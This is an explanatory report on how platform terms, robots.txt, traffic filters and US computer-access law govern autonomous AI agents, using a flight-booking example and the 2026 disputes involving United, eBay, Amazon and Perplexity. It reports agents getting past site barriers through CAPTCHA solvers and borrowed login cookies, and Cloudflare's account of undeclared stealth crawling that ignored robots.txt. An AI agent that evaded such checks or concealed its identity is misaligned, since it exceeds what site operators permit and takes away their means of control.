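# How platform terms of service regulate autonomous AI agents

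## Agents, platforms and private rules

Platform terms of service are contracts that set private companies' conditions for using a website, an app, an email account or a rented server. Companies wrote most of these contracts for human customers, but the contracts now also govern AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on websites, software or accounts. OpenAI, Meta, Google and others promise agents that will book a dinner reservation, clean out an inbox or buy shoes, according to a report in The Verge that Slashdot excerpted in *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). To do these tasks, agents must use services that other companies own, and those companies decide which agents may act, how fast, and under what name.

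Little public law deals directly with AI agents. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) found that, as of July 2026, US federal legislative activity on agents consisted of mentions in a House appropriations report and the annual defence act, and a discussion draft from one senator. They knew of no state legislation on the topic. Older laws and contracts apply instead, and they argue that these leave platforms "practically unlimited discretion" to block agents.

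### Agents, crawlers and fraudulent bots

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent more exactly as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, where a language model decides during the task which actions to take, in what order and how many. Besides the model, an agent usually has a record of what it has done so far and a set of tools, such as web requests, code execution and email. Many also have a long-term memory and checks that the developer has told the agent to apply to its own behaviour. A script that follows steps fixed by a programmer is not an agent in this sense. The difference matters for anyone writing rules, because even the company that built the agent cannot list in advance the pages it will open.

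The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The agent provider is the company that builds and runs the agent, such as Perplexity for its Comet browser or Meta for Muse. In delegation, the user authorises the agent to act within set limits. A platform is any private service the agent must use or pass through, including those run by companies the user has never heard of. One company can have more than one of these roles. For example, Meta runs an agent and also owns some of the largest sites that users might send other companies' agents to.

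A crawler fetches many web pages to index or copy them, as search engines do. It serves its operator's purpose and usually doesn't need to log in to an account. An agent does a task for one user, often while logged in as that user. Some companies' terms already make this distinction. United Airlines lets search engines index its public pages but requires written permission for AI agents, as Southern reported in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (2026).

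A fraudulent bot may use exactly the same techniques as an agent to fill in forms, log in and pay, but it acts without authority. It tries stolen passwords or poses as a customer who never sent it. A website cannot directly observe whether a person has authorized the software. Pattison and colleagues concede that a site cannot distinguish a malicious bot from an agent that opens paywalled pages with a subscriber's valid login but doesn't identify itself.

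The distinction between agents and crawlers is also unclear. An agent asked to choose a restaurant may collect reviews from dozens of pages, or have a second program collect them. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query may generate twenty times the traffic of a human visitor. That figure is hearsay, and the same paper attributes most of today's automated load to programs gathering training data, but the figure helps explain why a site might treat one person's request as a mass download. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) lists both agents that sites mistake for scrapers (programs that copy content in bulk) and agents that sites block on purpose.

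### One flight booking, six sets of rules

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight for Friday and email the receipt to her employer.

The agent's software first sends the request to a language model, which returns the first step, opening the airline's website. If the agent provider rents the model from another company, it must follow that company's usage policy, which typically forbids things like fraud and spam. Booking a flight doesn't break these rules, but the model provider still receives every instruction, can train the model to refuse some of them, and can close the agent provider's account. The model's maker doesn't have this control if the agent runs on an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's files and use them without an account.

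The agent's browser often runs on a rented server, so the cloud host's acceptable use policy applies next. If the host receives complaints about attacks or spam from a server, it can shut that server down. A user who runs the agent on her own laptop avoids this policy as well.

The request for the airline's home page may then pass through a content delivery network before it reaches the airline, as happens on many sites. Companies such as Cloudflare run these networks, which carry and filter traffic for many websites. Website defences have long relied on a few signals: the user-agent string (the line in which the software identifies itself), the reputation of the network address, traces of a browser running without a screen, and request rates too high for a human. The user has no contract with the company that runs the filter. If the filter rejects her agent, she may learn only that the page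 did not load.

In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), Rijo reports Cloudflare's argument that website operators can see an agent but not the person behind it. When many customers share one agent, blocking it to stop one abuser also blocks everyone else. A "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code that stands for a single account, now lets sites act on that account alone.

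If the request gets through, the airline's own terms apply, and United would not allow the booking. In November 2026 United banned agents from making reservations for travellers, citing security risks and a possible breach of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). The ban also applies to check-in and account changes, and it covers "unauthorized third-party" agents, in the wording of Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). United can therefore still admit agents it chooses.

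At another airline, the agent would go on to pay. Major US banks have begun to restrict agents' access to customer accounts, citing security, as Abdullahi reported in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (2026). Those restrictions most directly affect agents that log in to a bank. An agent that types a stored card number into the airline's form is instead subject to the card issuer's ordinary fraud checks, which may or may not flag a purchase made at an odd hour from an unfamiliar machine.

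Finally, the agent sends the receipt from the user's mailbox, which is subject to the email service's rules on spam, how many messages an account may send, and how outside software may connect. A single receipt is unlikely to break any of them.

An agent must pass all six of these gates to finish its task, so the strictest platform in effect sets the rule for the whole task. No platform observes every step, however, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that a step's significance for governance depends on the steps before it. Sending an email is harmless after a booking but alarming after copying a customer database, yet the email service handles the same kind of message in both cases.

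### What makes a private rule work as regulation

A private rule works as regulation when it has three parts: a stated rule, a way to notice a breach, and a sanction.

Websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay out of some or all of their pages. Compliance is voluntary, and the file cannot detect or stop visitors. Most scrapers have respected it anyway, according to Pattison and colleagues, who name PerplexityBot as one that did not. To enforce the request, a site has to add separate detection and penalties.

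Platforms often have trouble detecting agents that break their rules. A clause reading "no automated access" is clear enough, but an agent can operate the user's own logged-in browser, which removes most of the signals that used to reveal automation. A platform can compensate with a heavier sanction. Nikita Bier, head of product at the social network X, threatened to ban any user who experimented with this kind of software.

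For the flight booking, each platform has a different party to its contract and different means of enforcement:

| Platform | Other party to its contract | Possible evidence of a breach | Likely sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Agent provider | Text of the requests | Refusal, loss of access to the model |
| Cloud host | Agent provider | Complaints, outgoing traffic | Shutdown of the server |
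| Content delivery network | Airline | Signals in the web request | Block, or a test for a human |
| Airline | User | Pattern of logins and bookings | Refused booking, closed account |
| Bank or card issuer | User | Unusual login or payment | Declined payment, locked account |
| Email service | User | Volume of messages, spam reports | Sending cap, suspended account |

The airline's contract is with the traveller, but the agent provider mostly decides how the agent behaves. The easiest sanction for the airline to apply therefore falls on the traveller, who knows least about what the software did. To act against the agent provider, the airline has to block the agent technically or go to court.

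*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives a longer list of what a platform's rules should settle, including what information agents can see and how the platform adjudicates conflicts. By its account, such rules can turn a crowd of agents into something like a society, whereas agents that meet through ad hoc channels on the open internet have no shared structure. The flight booking falls in between, because each of the six companies has rules but they have no common procedure for a dispute involving two of them.

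### Contract, technical barrier and public law

Legal scholars use the term "private ordering" for private parties making and enforcing rules without the state. Belli and Venturini (2016), in *Private ordering and the rise of terms of service as cyber-regulation*, argue that online companies combine three powers that constitutions usually keep apart. Companies write the terms and can change them at will, which resembles legislation. They build the terms into their software, which resembles execution, and they can require users to resolve disputes through a procedure the company chooses, which resembles adjudication.

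Belli and Venturini dispute the usual defence of this arrangement, that people sign voluntarily. Following the legal scholar Niva Elkin-Koren, they argue that freedom of contract protects people only when they are informed and choose freely, and that one side drafts standard terms alone. They grant that private rule-makers can work faster than governments because they have fewer procedures to follow, but they worry about the purposes this speed serves. Their research centre reviewed the terms of 50 online platforms and found that avoiding liability was a key consideration in the clauses on due process and free expression.

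A technical barrier works differently from a contract, much as a speed bump slows a car while a speed limit threatens the driver with a fine. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made this argument in his 1999 book *Code*, which treats law as one of four constraints on behaviour, alongside social norms, markets and physical architecture. He counted software as architecture, hence the slogan "code is law". He also warned that private interests would set the internet's rules if government did not, writing in a short essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, that "when government steps aside, it's not as if nothing takes its place".

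In *Regulation by Software*, Grimmelmann (2005) accepted that software regulates but denied that it is just another kind of architecture. Software is automated, because it decides without further human judgment, and immediate, because it prevents conduct that law would punish afterwards. Speed bumps share both properties, but software is also plastic, meaning that programmers can build almost any rule they can describe precisely. Grimmelmann derived four tendencies from these properties, all of which matter for agents.

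Software applies rigid rules and cannot weigh a standard such as "reasonable use". A traffic filter can count requests per minute but cannot determine whether a traveller really sent the agent. Software can also regulate without revealing what it prohibits, so a user may see only that a page fails to load. An airline may choose never to enforce a ban in its terms, but a filter enforces its rules every time, and the user has to find a way to undo the result. People can also hack software, and small errors can make it fail suddenly.

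The last tendency has grown more important since 2005. Users now give agents their login cookies, connect them to CAPTCHA solvers (tools that defeat tests meant to stop software), and run them in ordinary browsers. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which each new defence is soon followed by a workaround.

Public law mostly supports a platform's contract terms and technical barriers. If an agent gets past a barrier, the platform can sue for breach of contract or invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 US statute against unauthorised access to computers. Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting in court over whether a user's permission is enough to make access authorised. Platforms can also sue for trespass to chattels, an older common-law claim for interference with someone's property. In 2000 eBay used it to stop an auction aggregator whose crawler made up about 1.5%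 of eBay's daily traffic. Intel lost a similar claim in 2003 against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired its servers. A claim against a single agent booking a single flight would seem likely to fail for the same reason.

### Two tests

The rest of the evidence has to show whether private rules control what agents do and whether the companies that write those rules are accountable to anyone.

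A rule is effective if it changes what agents do as intended. The better evidence for this is a comparison of what agents do with and without the rule. A count of blocked requests is not enough, because an agent that a site blocks under its own name may return disguised as a person. Judging effectiveness also requires knowing the rule's purpose, which is not always obvious. *Delegation Rights* (2026) accepts fraud prevention, privacy and system load as legitimate reasons to restrict agents, but notes that a blanket ban may also protect a platform from new software that comes between it and its customers. A ban could provide that protection very well while doing nothing about fraud. Evaluators should therefore judge a rule by the purpose the platform has declared, but also consider whether it serves one the platform has not disclosed.

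A rule is accountable if those it affects can learn of it, contest it and have it reviewed. Those affected include the user, the agent provider and sometimes the website, when a content delivery network's default settings turn away customers the site would have welcomed. A ban in an airline's published terms meets the first condition, though a traveller may have nowhere to argue that her agent was safe. A silent filter does not meet even the first condition, and Pattison and colleagues point out that a user cannot tell when a platform is covertly slowing or blocking her agent, and may well conclude that she picked a bad one.

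## What platforms write about agents, and whom it binds

eBay's user agreement has long forbidden customers to use "any robot, spider, scraper" or other automated means on the site without eBay's permission. The version that took effect on 20 February 2026 keeps that sentence and adds a parenthesis. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, set the old and new clauses side by side. Automated means now include "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" (LLM stands for large language model) and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

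The addition probably changed little legally, because the old clause already covered automated access "for any purpose". But it rules out the argument that a clause written against scrapers doesn't apply to a shopping assistant.

### The kinds of clause

The oldest clauses forbid automation itself. Pattison and colleagues find variants of "no bots" and "no automated access or scraping" in the terms of Amazon, LinkedIn, eBay and the New York Times, and list WhatsApp among the platforms that restrict automated access. Amazon's Conditions of Use have long given customers a licence that excludes robots and similar data-gathering tools. LinkedIn tells members not to use bots or other unauthorised automation to add contacts or send messages, and WhatsApp forbids bulk and automatic messaging. A clause about data gathering fits a price scraper better than an agent buying a single item. Amazon nevertheless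 relied on its Conditions of Use when it blocked Meta's Muse agent in September 2026, according to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026).

Other clauses forbid agents unless the platform has agreed in advance. eBay has such a clause, and Williams-Sonoma, the cookware retailer, emailed one to its customers in October 2026. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports that customers may not let any "agent", "assistant", bot or AI-enabled software use their accounts or buy for them without the company's written permission. The customer's own consent is not enough, because Williams-Sonoma reserves the right to block third parties "including where you have purported to authorize such access".

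A clause that allows agents only with the platform's permission is close to a ban for an individual shopper, since a retailer like Williams-Sonoma is unlikely to give her written permission. A large agent provider can negotiate. Meta, for example, has arranged for Muse to shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, according to a Verge report excerpted on Slashdot.

Williams-Sonoma also requires any automated tool that interacts with its sites to identify itself as automated. The requirement applies even to agents the company has approved. If an unapproved agent passes as a person, the company can cite a second breach, on top of violating the ban. The company can more easily refuse an unapproved agent that identifies itself.

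Clauses on credentials regulate agents indirectly. A rule against sharing a password was written with friends and relatives in mind, but it also covers an agent provider that stores the customer's login. It fits less well when the agent runs in a browser where the customer has already signed in, because the software may never see the password. American Express warned customers in late November 2026 that an agent which "signs in to your account with your credentials" might no longer be able to connect. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) quotes the notice.

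eBay's words about "human review" come closest to a rule designed for agents, since they concern how the agent works and who approves the purchase. The clause doesn't define review. A user who approves each basket before payment has surely reviewed the order, but a user who told the agent "buy it if it drops below $80" may not have. And an agent that does stop for approval is still an "LLM-driven bot", so review alone does not make it lawful under the agreement. It still needs eBay's permission.

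Some retailers shift the risk to customers instead of restricting agents. CNBC, as quoted by Slashdot, found sites adding terms that disclaim liability when a purchase by a user's AI goes wrong. Williams-Sonoma restricts agents and also holds customers responsible for everything done through their accounts, "whether or not you authorized that activity".

### How platforms treated earlier bots

Platforms had rules for bots well before language models could make purchases. For *Not all who are bots are evil* (2022), Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues read, mostly in August and September 2020, the policies, developer documents and forums of nine platforms: Discord, Facebook, Telegram, Twitter, WhatsApp, Wikipedia, Slack, Viber and Stack Overflow. They coded each platform for how it defined automated accounts, what it allowed and forbade them to do, and how it punished breaches.

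Few of the nine platforms defined a bot. Twitter defined one as "an automated account – nothing more or less". Most platforms let bots perform tasks such as exchanging messages with users, and nearly all let them read some user or platform data. Labelling was less consistent. Telegram and Wikipedia required the word "bot" in the account's name, Viber made developers register bots separately, and Discord gave bots their own rate limits. Twitter asked developers to disclose that an account was automated but had not yet provided a clear way to do so.

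The study relies on documents, so it cannot show how strictly platforms applied these rules. It does show that platforms assumed a bot would have its own account, which they could label, limit or delete without affecting a person's account. Discord called a bot "a separate type of user account dedicated to automation", and Telegram called bots special users. That assumption fails for today's agents, such as one shopping on eBay in 2026 through the customer's account. eBay has no separate account to label, and any suspension applies to the customer's account, including her purchase history and seller ratings.

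### The blocks of autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, several large companies excluded agents, some by publishing terms, others by technical means, and a few perhaps by accident.

| Company | What agents cannot do | Reason given | Basis for the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | Reach customers' accounts | Security | Company confirmed it |
| Charles Schwab | Reach customers' accounts | Security | Company confirmed it |
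| American Express | Sign in with a customer's credentials | Not reported | Notice to customers |
| Williams-Sonoma | Shop without written permission | No comment | Published terms |
| eBay | Browse listings, for some agents including Muse | A "selective" approach to third parties | Users' experience, partly confirmed |
| Delta Air Lines | Book tickets | No integration for outside agents | Press reports; Delta has not confirmed a deliberate block |
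| Cars.com, Amtrak | Use sites that used to work | None | Users' reports only |

The banks have given the most specific reason. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, told investors in October that some agents use shared credentials and read the screen to move money, and called these methods unsafe. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article, also reports his warning that customers who hand over their credentials may be liable for what the agent does. A bank could object to these methods and still admit agents through another channel.

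Retailers share this worry to a lesser degree, since a wrong grocery order costs less than a wrong transfer. Visa tested 22 models from 12 AI laboratories on shopping tasks such as buying a television or a laptop, and they failed about 43% of the runs, according to the CNBC report that Slashdot quotes. In more than half of the failures, or over a fifth of all runs, the agent bought something that didn't meet the customer's stated requirements. Each of these purchases could become a return or a disputed charge.

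Several companies that block outside agents have their own, which makes their motives harder to judge. KQED notes that Williams-Sonoma's "AI Sous Chef", Olive, looks likely to be the only agent its site allows. Amazon's Buy for Me purchases other brands' goods on those brands' websites. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to work with outside agents over time if the "value exchange" is right, a commercial condition that has little to do with safety. eBay told CX Network that its rules keep interactions "predictable and safe" and let it apply suitable usage limits.

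eBay has blocked more than unreviewed orders. A reader told The Verge about using Muse for several weeks to compile a daily digest of watches for sale, with prices, shipping costs and notes on condition, until the agent could no longer retrieve any listings. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that access still looked inconsistent on 12 November, and that eBay's spokesperson declined to say whether the company had brought in new limits. The text of the agreement covers the digest even though it placed no orders, but the concern about human review doesn't apply to it.

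An outsider often cannot tell whether a platform is blocking an agent deliberately or by mistake. Muse ran into checks at Walmart, one of Meta's partners, but Walmart said it had not built them to stop the assistant. An August audit by Billions Network, an agent security company, found that Target sometimes blocks shopping agents "by accident", while Coach and Gap let them browse but not check out. The users' reports about Cars.com and Amtrak are therefore weak evidence of a deliberate decision by either company. Some platforms deliberately allow agents. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, admitted Muse in the same month that Amazon banned it, as Goswami reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026).

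Platforms are writing these rules before most of their customers have an agent, and the sums at stake are still small. Bain & Company, a consultancy, estimated that agents made 0.4% of online purchases worldwide in November, accounting for 0.2% of their value.

### When terms bind a visitor

A company can publish any terms it likes, but contract law determines whether they bind someone. For a website, US courts mainly ask whether the visitor got reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and did something that clearly showed agreement.

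Users who tick a box beside a link to the terms, an arrangement lawyers call clickwrap, are normally bound by them. Courts are much more sceptical of browsewrap, where the terms sit behind a link at the foot of the page with a statement that anyone using the site accepts them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to hold a customer to browsewrap terms even though the link appeared near the checkout buttons. But a user who actually knows the terms can be bound without clicking. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), another appeals court bound a company that had queried a database every day and knew what terms came with the answers.

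Most of the agents in the autumn disputes act inside a customer's account. The customer agreed to the platform's terms when she opened the account, perhaps ten years ago, and the platform has since changed them and told her by email. If the notice was clear and she kept using the site, the new clause on agents probably binds her, whether or not she read it.

The harder case is an agent that opens the account and accepts the terms itself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, partly addresses this. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to one without review by a person. Such agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they did or saw the resulting terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because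 an electronic agent took part, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

The question is then whether an agent's acceptance of terms can be attributed to its user. If a user tells an agent to buy a flight and the agent accepts the airline's terms to do so, the acceptance looks like hers, because she started the program for that purpose. Attribution is less clear when an agent sent to compare prices decides by itself to open an account and agrees to arbitration. The drafters of the uniform act had rule-following programs in mind, but their commentary foresaw software that might one day act autonomously and left courts to read the definition accordingly.

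Mistakes by a customer's own agent are another gap. The uniform act lets a person undo an error made while dealing with someone else's automated system if that system gave no chance to correct it. It has no equally direct rule for a customer whose own agent bought the wrong television, so she may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

Lawyers who advise agent providers treat it as unsettled whether an agent can form a contract for its user. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, written for the law firm Fenwick, Melcher, Culp and Harned warn that if it cannot, the user may not be bound by the platform's terms, which gives the platform a reason to remove the agent, and the platform may try to hold the developer directly liable. They suggest building agents that pause and show the terms to the user for approval, or at least log the terms they accept and show the user the log afterwards.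 The advice is sensible, but an agent saves little effort if its user has to approve six sets of terms to book one flight.

### Whether the agent provider is a party

An agent's provider has often not agreed to the platform's terms. A contract generally binds only those who made it, and Perplexity does not become a customer of Williams-Sonoma just because one of its users shops there. KQED reports that in August 2026, in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit held that the user is the one accessing the site when an agent shops, but left companies free to set rules through their terms. If that is right, the terms bind the user and not the provider.

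A platform has some ways around this. The provider may have its own accounts and so have accepted the same terms. It may have carried on after receiving a letter that quoted the terms, which would bring the case closer to the facts of *Register.com*. The platform can also argue that the provider induced customers to break their contracts, which most states treat as a separate legal wrong. Melcher and colleagues list trespass, copyright, unfair competition and computer-access statutes as further grounds.

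Even a party that has accepted the terms may not be bound on every visit. Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells web data, for scraping Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had accounts on both and had accepted their terms. In January 2024 a federal court in San Francisco ruled for Bright Data, because the terms governed what people did as users of the services and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data scraped while logged in. The court reasoned that someone viewing public pages while logged out is in the same position as someone with no account. Pattison and colleagues read the case as confirming a boundary between public and private data. But the court was interpreting Meta's wording, and another platform could write its terms to cover logged-out visits. It would then have to show that the visitor agreed to them.

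X, formerly Twitter, also lost to Bright Data four months later, in May 2024, but on another ground. X claimed that Bright Data had broken its terms by copying and selling public posts, and Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint. X's users own the copyright in their posts and X has only a non-exclusive licence, so X could not have sued for copyright infringement. Alsup held that X was using contract to control who copies the posts, and that this created a private copyright system in conflict with the one Congress had enacted. He therefore ruled that federal law displaced X's state-law claims over scraping and selling. X's separate claims about access to its servers failed because it had not plausibly alleged that the servers were harmed.

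Both rulings come from trial courts, so neither binds other judges. They help an agent that reads public pages, such as one that compares hotel prices while logged out or summarises a public thread. They do very little for an agent that logs in and buys something. The account's owner accepted the terms, and a rule against automated purchases isn't about copying, so there is no obvious reason for copyright law to displace it. Contract terms are therefore strongest against agents that act through accounts, which is also where agents are most useful. The earlier case of *hiQ v. LinkedIn* leaves roughly the same line between public pages and accounts.

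### Robots.txt

Terms of service are prose for people. Robots.txt is the older way to address software directly. A site places a plain text file at a fixed address at its root. A well-behaved crawler fetches the file before anything else, looks for the group of rules under its own name, and falls back on the rules for everyone if it finds none. A short file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
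Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /cart/
```

The site uses the first two lines to ask GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, to stay away entirely. It uses the last two to ask all other software to keep out of the shopping cart. The rules cover little besides names and paths, so a site cannot use them to ask an agent to search for flights but get a person's approval before paying.

Another weakness of robots.txt is that a site can treat crawlers differently only if each visits under its own name. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) distinguishes crawlers that collect training data, crawlers (such as ChatGPT-User) that fetch pages for an AI assistant, and crawlers that feed an AI search engine. Manic reports that Amazon had no separate name for Muse, so robots.txt was no use to Amazon.

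eBay has stretched the format. In late 2025 it added a "Robots & Agent Policy" to the file, written in ordinary English and banning buy-for-me agents in nearly the words that later entered its user agreement. Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025) dates the change to some time after 6 October. On the address that handles its shopping carts, eBay asks all automated agents to stay out except Google's shopping bot, according to CX Network. A traditional crawler cannot parse an English sentence. A language model can, and a provider whose agent has read the policy would find it hard to deny knowing about it.

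The robots.txt file is not binding by itself. The published standard states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. Ignoring them is not illegal, although Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* calls it bad internet etiquette. The system worked for decades because search engines wanted the goodwill of the sites they indexed, and the sites wanted to be found. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that scrapers have no such reason to cooperate and often don't.

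### How much software obeys

In the most direct experiment, Taein Kim and colleagues changed the robots.txt files on their own university's websites in 2025 and monitored the logs. Over 40 days they tracked 130 bots that identified themselves, along with many that did not. Bots complied less as the instructions tightened from a mild request to a request to stay off the site. Some types, including the crawlers behind AI search engines, rarely fetched the file. The design is good because the researchers controlled the rule and could see behaviour change with it. However, the study covers only one institution, and its per-bot results rely on bots that identified themselves, which are presumably better behaved.

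Commercial figures suggest that AI bots are ignoring robots.txt more often. TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots for access, found that 3.3% of AI bot requests ignored the file in the last quarter of 2024 and about 13% did in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits if publishers lose faith in voluntary rules, and its clients are not a random sample of the web, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The rate can also rise because websites add more restrictions. According to 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*, a 2024 analysis of 14,000 websites by the Data Provenance Initiative, an academic group, found that about 5% had changed their files to restrict AI scrapers, most of them within a year.

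Some publishers no longer rely on asking AI bots to stay out. Southern reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (2026) that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and allow only those on an approved list.

These figures all count requests, not agents in the strict sense. Cloudflare and Perplexity disagree about whether a request made for one user should obey robots.txt at all.

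In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers" to get around sites' instructions. Cloudflare's engineers had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and posted robots.txt files that disallowed all bots. They asked Perplexity questions about the sites and received detailed answers. Cloudflare attributed three to six million undeclared requests a day to Perplexity, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones, and removed the company from its list of verified bots. In the same test of ChatGPT, OpenAI's software read the robots.txt file and stopped crawling.

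Perplexity replied that most of the undeclared requests Cloudflare attributed to it came from other customers of a browser service, which it said it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. More fundamentally, it argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it isn't crawling, since Perplexity neither stores the page for an index nor trains on it. In its documentation, Google takes a similar view of its own user-triggered tools, which generally ignore robots.txt. Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* sided with Perplexity on this point and argued that Cloudflare had conflated fetching pages for users with the entirely different practice of building a training index.

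Techdirt's objection is reasonable but incomplete. In Cloudflare's test, somebody asked about a particular site, which is closer to opening a browser than to copying the web. But Cloudflare also accused Perplexity of concealing who was visiting, and the argument about users doesn't answer that. A program could have the right to read a page for its user and still be obliged to identify itself honestly to the site. Cloudflare and Perplexity also give conflicting accounts of the volume of undeclared traffic, and both have a commercial interest in the dispute.

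### Permission manifests

Marro and colleagues, writing for a working group on lightweight agent standards, propose a file called agent-permissions.json, in which a site could state what agents may do on its pages instead of only telling them to stay out. The file sits at a fixed address on the site, and a single page can link to its own version to override the general one. Among related proposals, llms.txt helps models find and read a site's content, and AIPref lets publishers state whether others may train on their content.

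For the airline in the flight example, a file that follows the paper's format could read:

```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-11-01",
    "author": "Example Air"
  },
  "resource_rules": [
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#search-flights",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
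      }
    },
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#pay-now",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
    },
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": ".no-agent",
      "allowed": false
    }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {
      "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Cancel a booking made by a person."
    }
  ]
}
```

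The metadata gives the version, date and author. Each resource rule names an action and the part of the page it applies to. Here the agent may press the search button up to ten times an hour, may press the payment button only after a person has confirmed, and may not interact with anything the airline has marked as closed to agents. Ordinary software can check these rules without interpreting them. The guidelines cover conduct that can't be tied to a single button. They are written as sentences, and the agent's language model has to work out whether they apply. An optional fourth field points to an API, if the airline prefers agents to use one.

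The manifest format could express much of what platforms now write in prose. eBay could address its concern about orders without human review in one line attached to one button, and the watch digest could continue. A manifest might also ease the problem of notice, because a provider whose agent fetched the file could hardly deny receiving the rules. A court would still have to decide whether reading the file counts as agreeing to them.

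The manifest has no means of enforcement, as Marro and colleagues accept. They "suspect" that many agents would comply with usable rules, as the big search engines do, and that sites could then block only the rest. They do not test this, and the robots.txt experiment gives some reason for doubt, since compliance fell as the requests grew more demanding. They also concede that sites that depend on human attention, such as those funded by advertising, may not want this arrangement. Their intended users are shops, booking services and documentation sites. Amazon and eBay belong to that group, but Amazon has walled off its site entirely, according to the CNBC report that Slashdot quotes, and eBay calls its own approach to third parties selective.

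## Whose permission counts: the user's or the platform's

When a customer sends an agent into her Amazon account, the agent has her permission but not Amazon's. In computer law, authorisation means permission to enter a computer or some part of it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes entry without authorisation a crime and a ground for a civil suit. But the Act does not define authorisation or settle who can give it when a customer holds an account on a company's computer.

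A platform's terms may not bind an agent provider that never agreed to them. The Act matters to platforms because its ban on unauthorised access applies to everyone, including such providers.

### Two views of authorisation

Perplexity holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions, as Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* summarised it. As an argument, this runs:

1. Amazon lets the customer enter her own account.
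2. She may enter it with whatever software she likes.
3. An agent that follows her instructions is software she is using.
4. Her permission is therefore enough.

Amazon's argument runs:

1. The account is on Amazon's computers, and a computer's owner decides who may enter.
2. Amazon admitted the customer, and she cannot transfer that permission to another company.
3. When an agent works in her account, another company is acting there.
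4. That company therefore needs Amazon's permission as well as hers.

The two arguments conflict most directly over the third premise. Perplexity compared its agent to a browser that fills in a saved address, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers directed the agent through the shop, so the agent's actions should count as Perplexity's. Both descriptions are partly right. The agent does start with the customer's request, but unlike an autofill tool, it can choose which television to buy.

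The second premise of Perplexity's argument is also open to doubt. Amazon could accept that an agent is the customer's tool and still forbid her to use it, just as a museum can admit a visitor but refuse her tripod. That rule would apply to the customer, though, and would not be a reason to call Perplexity an intruder.

### Computer-access law before agents

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company that sues under the provision Amazon used must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information as a result. It must also prove that the computer was "protected", which in practice includes almost any machine on the internet, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

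The closest precedent favoured Amazon. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage several social networks at once, and its users gave it their Facebook logins. It then used their accounts to promote itself to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter in December 2008 and blocked Power's network address, and Power switched to other addresses. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent had arguably been enough to authorise Power's access at first, but that Facebook's letter ended that authorisation.

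The court compared Facebook to a bank. A man may have his friend's key and her permission to open her safe deposit box, but the bank can still throw him out and ban him if he arrives with a shotgun. He needs permission from both his friend and the bank. But the court also said that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the Act.

The Supreme Court then read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a number plate in a law-enforcement database, using his valid login. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose, because the part of the system he used was open to him. It described the test as whether the gates are up or down. On the government's reading, an employee could have committed a crime by reading the news on a work computer against company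 policy. In a footnote, the court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies can too.

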